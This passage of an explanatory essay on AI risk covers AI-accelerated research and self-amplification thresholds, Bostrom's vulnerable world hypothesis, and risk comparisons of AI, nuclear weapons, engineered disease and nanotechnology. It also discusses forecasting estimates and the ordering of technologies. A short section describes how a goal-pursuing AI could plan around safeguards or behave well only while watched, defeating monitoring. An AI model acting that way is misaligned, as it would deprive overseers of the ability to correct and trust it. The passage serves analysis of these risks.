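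Researchers outside Anthropic disagree about how much to discount the growth in its lines of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calculated that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR dispute his conclusion. One guess, in a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The two estimates differ largely because they value the extra code differently, and counting lines doesn't measure that value.

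Faster coding also helps less as other tasks come to fill the day. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it. OpenAI reports that its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, when its records begin, but their supply of computing power had also grown.

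Another approach is to ask the researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the company had framed the questions. METR's own survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, produced estimates of between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's research has also shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and an influential 2025 experiment found that AI tools made engineers less productive.

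Faster research should eventually produce better models sooner. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic reports that this length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. But developers were also adding computing power and staff, and changing how they trained their models, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

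These measurements make it likely that AI now speeds up some parts of AI research considerably. The speedup for research as a whole is uncertain and could be well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to answer this, and their comparison of 15% with 9% rests on a short calculation. They measured models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From past models, they estimated that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency (getting the same result from half the training computation) adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, which corresponds to an *r* of 1. On those figures, the loop can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort,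 which means an increase of about 15% a point, compounded continuously.

They estimated AI's actual contribution by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and a fourfold gain by the end. The fourfold figure came from a poll of Anthropic's staff, and they thought it was very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9% a point. The loop would need to be nearly twice as strong as this.

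This margin looks safe because the fourfold figure is generous. The figure also describes tasks that people do, but research needs computing power too, so total research effort has probably risen by less. However, an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the recent rate would already be at the threshold. A recent rise is plausible because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

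The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table applies their formula to four of these, still assuming that research effort triples each year. Some of the estimates cover only pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (*r*) | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
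|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining; the figure they used) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, and counting that extra effort would raise the threshold again. The calculation therefore suggests, but falls far short of proving, that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

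A loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. If two steps each account for half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, the total can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. This fits the contrast between Claude's success at speeding up code and the rejected papers. Progress could then accelerate in software and mathematics while staying slow in work that depends on judgement.

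Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely it was that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts could be compatible, because a system that can build its successor may still take longer to build each new generation than the last.

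## How the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons, engineered disease and nanotechnology compare

How dangerous a technology is depends on how fast its effects amplify themselves, who can obtain it, whether anyone would notice and what defences exist. A nuclear explosion amplifies itself far faster than an epidemic or AI research, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

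### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that physicists in the 1930s discover how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the students and professors it sent home would guess why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could also confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and people who only wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments might then restore order through constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions.

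Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The energy alone would be cheap by comparison. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculated that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

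Bostrom's argument depends on how many people are both able and willing to cause a disaster. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could. If a billion people are able to, the expected number of cities destroyed is about 100, but if only 10,000 are able to, it is 0.001.

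A technology that is harder to use can still threaten civilization if a single success does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

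He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and solving global problems together. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

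A technology can also be dangerous in the hands of a few powerful actors if it gives them a reason to take terrible risks. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be certain. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. The worry is that AI developers might likewise go ahead despite the risks, for fear that a competitor would build advanced AI first.

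The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warned that extreme cases make a poor basis for law. His first point weakens the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's hypothesis, because one discovery could change the situation without any earlier trend, as fission did. But this also makes the hypothesis very hard to test, and the general protection Bostrom describes, real-time surveillance of the whole world, would be a drastic measure to base on an untested claim.

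### Seven properties side by side

The table compares the four dangers on properties that affect how hard each danger is to control. Nobody has built the molecular machines in the nanotechnology column, so those entries come from arguments about designs.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Engineered disease | Nanotechnology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None comparable | Probably none | Many advanced chips to train a model, far fewer to run it |
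| People needed | A state programme | Perhaps a small skilled team | Many to invent it, perhaps few to misuse it | A large company to train a model, one person to misuse it |
| Ease of copying | Low: each bomb needs new material | High: it spreads by itself | High if it can replicate | High: a model is a file |
| Ease of detection | Fairly high | Low | Probably low | High for large data centres, low for copied models |
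| Defences | Mainly deterrence | Vaccines, treatment, isolation | None yet | Safeguards and monitoring, untested against far more capable systems |
| Civilian profit | Moderate, from nuclear power | Large, from biotechnology | Potentially very large | Very large |
| Goals of its own | No | No | No | Possibly |

Training a frontier AI model, like making plutonium, takes costly and scarce resources. But once the model is trained, anyone who downloads or steals it can copy it almost for free and run it on a small fraction of the chips used to train it, whereas a second bomb needs as much plutonium as the first. A virus is worse in one respect, because it spreads without help, while a copied model does nothing until it has chips to run on.

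It is unclear how many people it takes to make a dangerous pathogen. Williams and the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament report that participants disagreed about how hard it would be to engineer a virus that is both deadly and contagious enough. Most participants counted only confirmed attacks, so they found no case of a non-state group killing 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Many also doubted that states would want a weapon they could not aim.

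Large data centres are about as hard to hide as uranium enrichment plants. The biggest use as much electricity as a city, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of their advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could therefore count or withhold the chips, much as they control plutonium. A laboratory that makes a dangerous virus, however, can look like one that makes vaccines. Bostrom expected nanotechnology to be hard to regulate because it would need neither rare isotopes nor large, easily identifiable factories.

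This advantage of AI shrinks with time. A nuclear bomb will always need fissile material, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls every year. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years. Chip controls can hold back the most capable models of the day, but they can only delay the spread of older ones.

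States have no reliable physical defence against a large nuclear attack, so they rely on the threat of retaliation, which works only against an enemy who wants to survive. Medicine offers better protection against disease, but attackers may get ahead of it. Bostrom cited Australian researchers who altered a mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. The new virus killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones, and the researchers soon published their work. Bostrom also thought a destructive nanomachine would be easier to build than a defence against it. AI companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests. They can also monitor users and cut off access, but only while the model stays on computers they control.

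AI is especially hard to restrain because the general ability that makes a system commercially valuable could also make it dangerous. A power company can sell nuclear electricity without building a bomb, and a drug company can make medicines without making a plague. An AI developer can block some uses of its system, but it can't easily separate the useful product from the harmful one.

AI is also the only one of the four that might pursue goals of its own. A virus evades a vaccine through chance mutations, but an AI system with a goal could notice a safeguard and plan around it, or behave well only while people were watching. Companies already sell AI agents that pursue goals, but users set those goals. People disagree most about whether a future system would hold to a goal its makers never intended. Chip counts and monitoring would be much less useful against a system trying to defeat them.

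### Estimates of the risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave personal estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from these technologies over the following hundred years. He asked readers to treat the estimates as showing the right order of magnitude, since each could easily be three times too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the results of the tournament that Williams wrote about. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts, first alone and then in teams, and the institute paid them to persuade one another. The tournament included other questions about disease, but the institute asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in separate surveys before and after it. Those surveys required no written arguments, because the institute worried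 that arguments might spread dangerous ideas. The table gives median answers. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Disease | 3.3% (engineered only) | 1.01% | 0.012% |
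| Nanotechnology | Part of a 2% "other" category | Not asked | Not asked |

The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, their estimates were 20% and 9%.

AI ranks first in all three columns, but the order of the other dangers varies. Ord thought engineered disease about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war about six times as dangerous as disease. Specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their answers was largest for disease, at more than 80 to 1. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views.

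The experts were not a representative sample. Only seven biological experts completed the final survey. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their general outlook, as well as their knowledge of each subject, influenced their answers.

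Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show who is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked at 38 such questions with known outcomes. It found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' reassurance about AI, though they could still be right about extinction.

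The wording of the question can greatly change the answer. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Specialists are probably less easily swayed, but nobody knows by how much. Even AI experts can differ widely on the same question. In a survey that titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

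Forecasters have a better basis for their estimates when they can start from a historical rate. For a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, many teams in the tournament started from about 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. They still disagreed about which centuries to count and how much modern medicine had changed the odds. No comparable record exists for human extinction or for superintelligent machines.

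Some critics object to comparing risk estimates for speculative and demonstrated dangers as if the numbers meant the same thing. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, argues that governments have to prioritize, which is why they don't worry much about an alien invasion, and that a forecast of AI extinction isn't sufficient grounds for action.

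Another objection is that ranking uncertain estimates tends to push the most overestimated danger to the top. Suppose that ten dangers each carry a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and that each estimate is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one is ten times too high is

1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98%.

The danger at the top of the list will then almost certainly look ten times worse than it is. titotal (2026) built a more elaborate model of this effect in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* and got a factor of 50,000, but warned that the article was not rigorous science and was not written by an expert on the subject. The factor depends on the assumed size of the errors. The effect is still a good reason to distrust the exact figure for whichever danger ranks first.

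Critics also draw too sharp a contrast between demonstrated and speculative risks. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, but nobody has shown that they could end the species, so all four dangers are speculative as extinction risks. We therefore think the properties in the first table are a better guide to policy than the percentages in the second, because people can check many of those properties, such as who makes the chips and what a bomb requires.

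### AI as a multiplier of the other dangers

The dangers also overlap, although the percentages are listed separately. MichaelA points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that Ord's 10% for "unaligned" AI may or may not include systems that obey a malicious owner or upset the nuclear balance. A plague designed with AI could belong under both AI and engineered disease. Williams suggests that some specialists may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen when they gave their high estimates for disease.

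AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapons. Missile submarines are so hard to find that a country with them can expect to retaliate even after a surprise attack, so its enemies have little reason to strike first. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes these submarines easy to track, and AI might do this by analysing data from ocean sensors.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the link with disease more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They studied whether language models help beginners with the kinds of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked four hours a day in a real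 laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety classifiers. Those assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

The main test was whether participants could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within what chance would produce. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the group tended to get further through each procedure before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

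Part of the problem was that beginners could not tell good advice from bad. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or reagents, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The pooled estimate makes a very large benefit unlikely, but only for beginners using models from mid-2025. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't show that anyone who passed could have carried out a real attack.

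Anthropic was more worried about a newer model used by more capable people. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer's judgement of its own product is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. It does not contradict the trial, though, because a trained team can spot a wrong DNA sequence that a beginner would order, and can therefore get more out of the same model.

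Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether beginners now benefit much more. If AI mainly helps trained teams, it makes existing threats more capable but adds few new people for governments to watch. If it comes to help beginners as much, the number of people able to make a biological weapon could grow large enough to include someone willing to use one, even if such people are rare, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about glass and batteries.

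## Whether safe AI should come before other technologies

If several technologies could each end civilization, the order in which people develop them may matter as much as how dangerous each one is. Around 2001, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argued that AI should come first. They thought AI could be dangerous, but they expected safe AI to help people survive whatever came after it.

### The argument in 2001

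The first premise is that AI is the only dangerous technology that people can give a conscience. A molecular factory would make a weapon as readily as a medicine. Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI working in nanotechnology could work enthusiastically on defences and refuse to develop weapons. As a researcher, it would tend to produce protective and useful inventions before offensive ones. As an adviser with a reputation for honesty, it could reduce bias in political decisions.

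He also described a far more ambitious "Sysop Scenario", in which a Friendly superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do what they liked with their own share unless they tried to harm someone else. If someone tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the system would block the command. Nanotechnology would then stop being a danger, but only because one system controlled everything, which many people would consider a danger in itself.

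The second premise is that safe AI would do more to reduce the risks of nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the risks of AI. Nanotechnology might make AI more dangerous, because it could produce much faster computers, which would help people build AI but not make it safe. Yudkowsky also believed that AI was safer than nanotechnology, but called this "logically beside the point". If AI helps enough with nanotechnology, it can make sense to develop AI first even if AI is more dangerous.

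He concluded that people should take on Friendly AI first, and ideally finish it soon after computers became powerful enough. The weak point is the word "success" in the second premise, which compares safe AI with safe nanotechnology. People can only choose which one to attempt, and an attempt to build safe AI may produce unsafe AI, so the conclusion also depends on how likely each attempt is to fail.

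### Differential technological development

Bostrom turned the same idea into a general policy in 2002. He began with the limits of bans. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is worth having even if some people break it, because each violation does only a little harm. But a ban on machines that replicate in the wild might be worthless unless everyone obeys it, because a single violation could be fatal. He also thought it was probably impossible to stop any feasible technology with large commercial potential.

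He argued that people have more influence over how fast different technologies develop, and therefore over which comes first. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, a policy he called differential technological development. In biology, for example, he said governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons and the means of spreading them. In nanotechnology, he said they should deploy defences before many independent powers can attack. An invention that helps attackers and defenders equally leaves security unchanged, though it may be useful against natural disasters.

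Bostrom thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it could reduce many dangers at once. It could advise people on policy, and it could shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence against them. Nanotechnology, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was for people who want the first superintelligence to come from "uploading" (copying a human mind into a computer) instead of from AI. They might want nanotechnology first because it would make uploading much easier.

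He returned to the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that superintelligence would also virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics. People would face only one great danger if superintelligence came first and went well, whereas if nanotechnology came first they would face its dangers and then those of superintelligence. But he added that the case for hurrying assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever people build it, and that delay could be better if the risk falls with time.

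### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that AI and nanotechnology each carry a 20% risk of destroying humanity if they come first. Safe AI would cut the later risk from nanotechnology to 2%, while safe nanotechnology would cut the later risk from AI only to 18%. The chance of surviving both is then

0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% with AI first, and

0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6% with nanotechnology first.

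The first technology is just as dangerous in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how well it protects people against the second.

Suppose that developers can put AI first only by hurrying, and that hurrying makes AI more dangerous. If *a* is the new risk from AI, the chance of survival with AI first is (1 − *a*) × 0.98, which falls below 65.6% when *a* exceeds about 33%. Racing to build AI first could therefore do more harm than letting other technologies come first. The table shows results under other assumptions.

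| Assumption | Survival with AI first | Survival with nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 78.4% | 65.6% |
| Hurrying raises the risk from AI to 40% | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Safe AI cuts the risk from nanotechnology only to 10% | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| AI carries an 80% risk, which safe nanotechnology cuts to 72% | 19.6% | 22.4% |

In the last row, safe nanotechnology still removes only a tenth of the risk from AI, but this raises people's chance of surviving AI from 20% to 28%. That large improvement outweighs everything AI would do to reduce the risk from nanotechnology. With the other numbers unchanged, the order reverses once the risk from AI passes about 69%. People who agree on how much each technology could reduce the other's risk may therefore disagree about which should come first because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

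The example also assumes that people will eventually build both technologies. If they could develop nanotechnology and never build AI, their chance of survival would be 80%, slightly better than with AI first. In 2002, Bostrom based his argument on the claim that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what". Anyone who thinks a permanent or very long ban is possible can reject that claim, and with it much of the case for putting AI first.

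### Risks that build up and risks met once

How much haste the argument justifies depends on whether the risks build up over time. If a nuclear standoff carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk over a century is about 18%, and ending the standoff in half the time would cut it to about 10%. Other risks come with a single change, such as switching on the first superintelligent system, and end once people get through it safely. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the first kind "state risks" and the second "step risks". Ord called the second kind "transition risks". Bostrom compared a step risk to crossing a minefield, which is no safer at twice the speed. Hurrying reduces state risks, but it may leave step risks unchanged or make them worse.

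*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the benefit of giving researchers more time to make AI safer against the risk from other dangers while people wait. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly risk from other dangers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that launching AI today would carry a 20% risk and that research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.2% a year, the best time to launch is in about 22 years, when the risk from AI would be about 2%. If they carry a risk of 2% a year, the best time is in only about two years, when the risk from AI would still be about 16%.

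Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also suggests that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the overall risk, presumably because such people would respond by launching sooner.

Bostrom favoured patience in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his book *Superintelligence*, he thought the risks that build up the longer the world goes without advanced AI were low compared with the risk from the transition to AI. This was a large part of why he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware. His view is consistent with developing AI before other dangerous technologies, because if nanotechnology is decades away, AI could be developed slowly and still arrive before it.

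### Growth as a way through danger

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress overall can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk per year for a while. One reason is that a society developing twice as fast spends half as long at each dangerous level of technology. Another is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk could then rise and later fall, as pollution has in some industrializing countries, a pattern they call the "existential risk Kuznets curve". In the 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

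This supports speed mainly when the risks build up with time. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the total transition risk unchanged if the risk is proportional to the number of experiments. If the risk per year rises more steeply than the rate of experiments, faster growth increases the total. Suppose people run 100 experiments, and each year's risk is the square of the number they run that year. Ten experiments a year for ten years give a total of 10² × 10 = 1,000 units of risk, while twenty a year for five years give 20² × 5 = 2,000. Risk could rise this steeply if people running many experiments at once had too little time to learn from each one.

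Even then, they find that some growth is better than none as long as any time-based risk exists, because stagnation leaves people exposed to it indefinitely. *Book Review*, a response to an earlier version of their paper, objects that their argument for growth applies mostly to risks that build up over time and less to transitions. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion, doubts that wealth would make societies cautious, because fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology at any level of wealth. The second objection matters more for AI, where much of the pressure to move fast comes from rivals.

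The model also gives no reason to develop AI before vaccines or nanotechnology, because it mostly deals with speeding up all technology together.

### Whether more time would make AI safer

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that waiting would not help, but his argument leaves out what researchers might learn in the meantime. Another argument for starting early appears in *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in *Superintelligence*. It holds that society will prepare seriously only once people are working on superintelligence, so an early start gives it more time to prepare. This argument applies only if the work then takes a long time.

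Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made a more detailed case for limited delay. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom surgery is risky but refusing it is eventually fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

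(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If superintelligence extended life to only 60 more years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend launching immediately at a 97% risk. In his models where safety improves over time, some delay is often best, though usually only a few years unless AI starts out very dangerous and becomes safer slowly. The best launch date is earlier when safety improves either very quickly or very slowly, because fast progress soon makes AI safe enough and slow progress makes waiting pointless.

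He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system capable of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the broad abilities of a person). For some weeks or months, researchers could make very rapid progress by studying the real system. Progress would stay fast for about another year, then slow as they ran out of easier problems. He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also notes that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

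The recommendation depends on counting only the interests of people now alive, and on rates of progress that Bostrom assumed because nobody has measured them. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left for future work the question of how to minimize existential risk, which is closer to the question he and Yudkowsky asked in 2001. For someone who cares as much about future generations as about people now alive, a delay of decades could be worth a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. The mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and in *full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

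### Whether anyone can choose the order

AI may make other dangerous technologies arrive sooner, whereas in the worked example it arrives, proves safe and then protects people from nanotechnology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into a much shorter period. It rejects the view that people need only solve alignment and can then leave every other problem to AI. If dangerous inventions arrive within months of one another, people may have no time to put defences in place, even defences that AI has already designed.

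Systems short of superintelligence could also be dangerous before protections against them exist. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and great-power war among the dangers that AI close to AGI might bring. In the worked example, putting AI first would lose its advantage if this period added a risk of more than about 16% that the other order avoided. If the same period would occur in either order, it would not affect the comparison. The danger would still be a reason to get through the period quickly, and Bostrom gives this as one reason to keep any pause short.

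The technologies also depend on each other. Better computers speed up both AI and biology, and an AI system that designs medicines can help to design poisons. Governments can fund vaccines ahead of weapons, but they can't easily speed up AI without also speeding up the technologies it makes possible. In 2002, Bostrom accepted that someone might have to use force to impose the order in which technologies are developed. He imagined a laboratory building a general-purpose nanotechnology factory when replicators were much easier to make than defences. If some countries refused to join a system of controls and persuasion failed, he thought other countries would be justified in attacking them. By 2026, he stressed that nobody fully controls when AGI arrives, and that attempts to change the timing could backfire, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers.

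AI has so far advanced well ahead of molecular nanotechnology, though nobody planned it that way. Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering came before both. The argument about nanotechnology now gives little practical reason to hurry AI development. Its best modern counterpart concerns engineered disease, since AI could help design vaccines and also help make pathogens. Bostrom's advice to speed up defences applies there even if one rejects his case for early superintelligence.

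### Yudkowsky's change of position

Yudkowsky at first wanted AI quickly because he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone soon. In a 1999 mailing-list message, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He thought a war fought with nanotechnology could come as early as 2003 and expected one before 2015, while his most realistic date for self-improving AI was 2020. Waiting therefore seemed to him more dangerous than almost any attempt to build AI. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he still saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to reach superintelligence as fast as possible. The forecast behind this urgency was badly wrong, since no such war happened.

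Yudkowsky gave a different reason for changing his mind. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realizing in late 2002 that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been deadly if they had worked at all. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed and had claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but the possibility of failure had never felt real to him. He decided that he should have refused to proceed until he knew for certain that it was safe.

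In the essay, Yudkowsky also answered the objection that a careful project will lose to careless ones. He wrote that he "was not being graded on a curve". A project could be better than all its rivals and still kill everyone, because safety depends on whether its system works, not on how other teams are doing. He suspected that researchers worried more about rivals because they could easily imagine someone else finishing first, while the death of everyone on Earth did not seem real to them. One reader replied that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that waited would probably not be first. Another answered that there is no point in building it sooner without a plan that leads to a good outcome.

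Both readers had a point. A careful team that stops doesn't prevent a careless team from going ahead, but finishing first helps only if the careful team's system is safe, or at least safer than the alternative. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought a good project would probably know how to make its AI Friendly. Once he stopped believing this, he had much less reason to want any project to hurry.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had gone much further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom writes in a 2026 paper that they see superintelligence as "an almost certain doom" if people build it now. They propose a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence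 eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

Yudkowsky therefore still argues that the order of technologies matters, but he now puts the enhancement of human intelligence ahead of AI. He had already written in December 2002 that he would like research organisations to pursue enhancement, but that humanity was not paying enough attention to support it and computers kept getting faster. His reversal also fits the last row of the table, in which AI is so dangerous that even a modest improvement in its safety is worth more than its help with other risks. People who put the risk from AI at 5% or 10% can accept his reasoning about order and still reject the ban.

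Yudkowsky's new position also conflicts with his own earlier objections to Joy. One was that a ban would leave AI to less careful groups, which matters much less if careful developers would fail too. But he had also argued that humanity was not united enough to enforce a ban, and that objection does not depend on how dangerous AI is. He had challenged anyone who claimed to be able to halt progress in computing to get every country to give up nuclear weapons first, which no one has done.

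## Why self-amplification makes being first valuable

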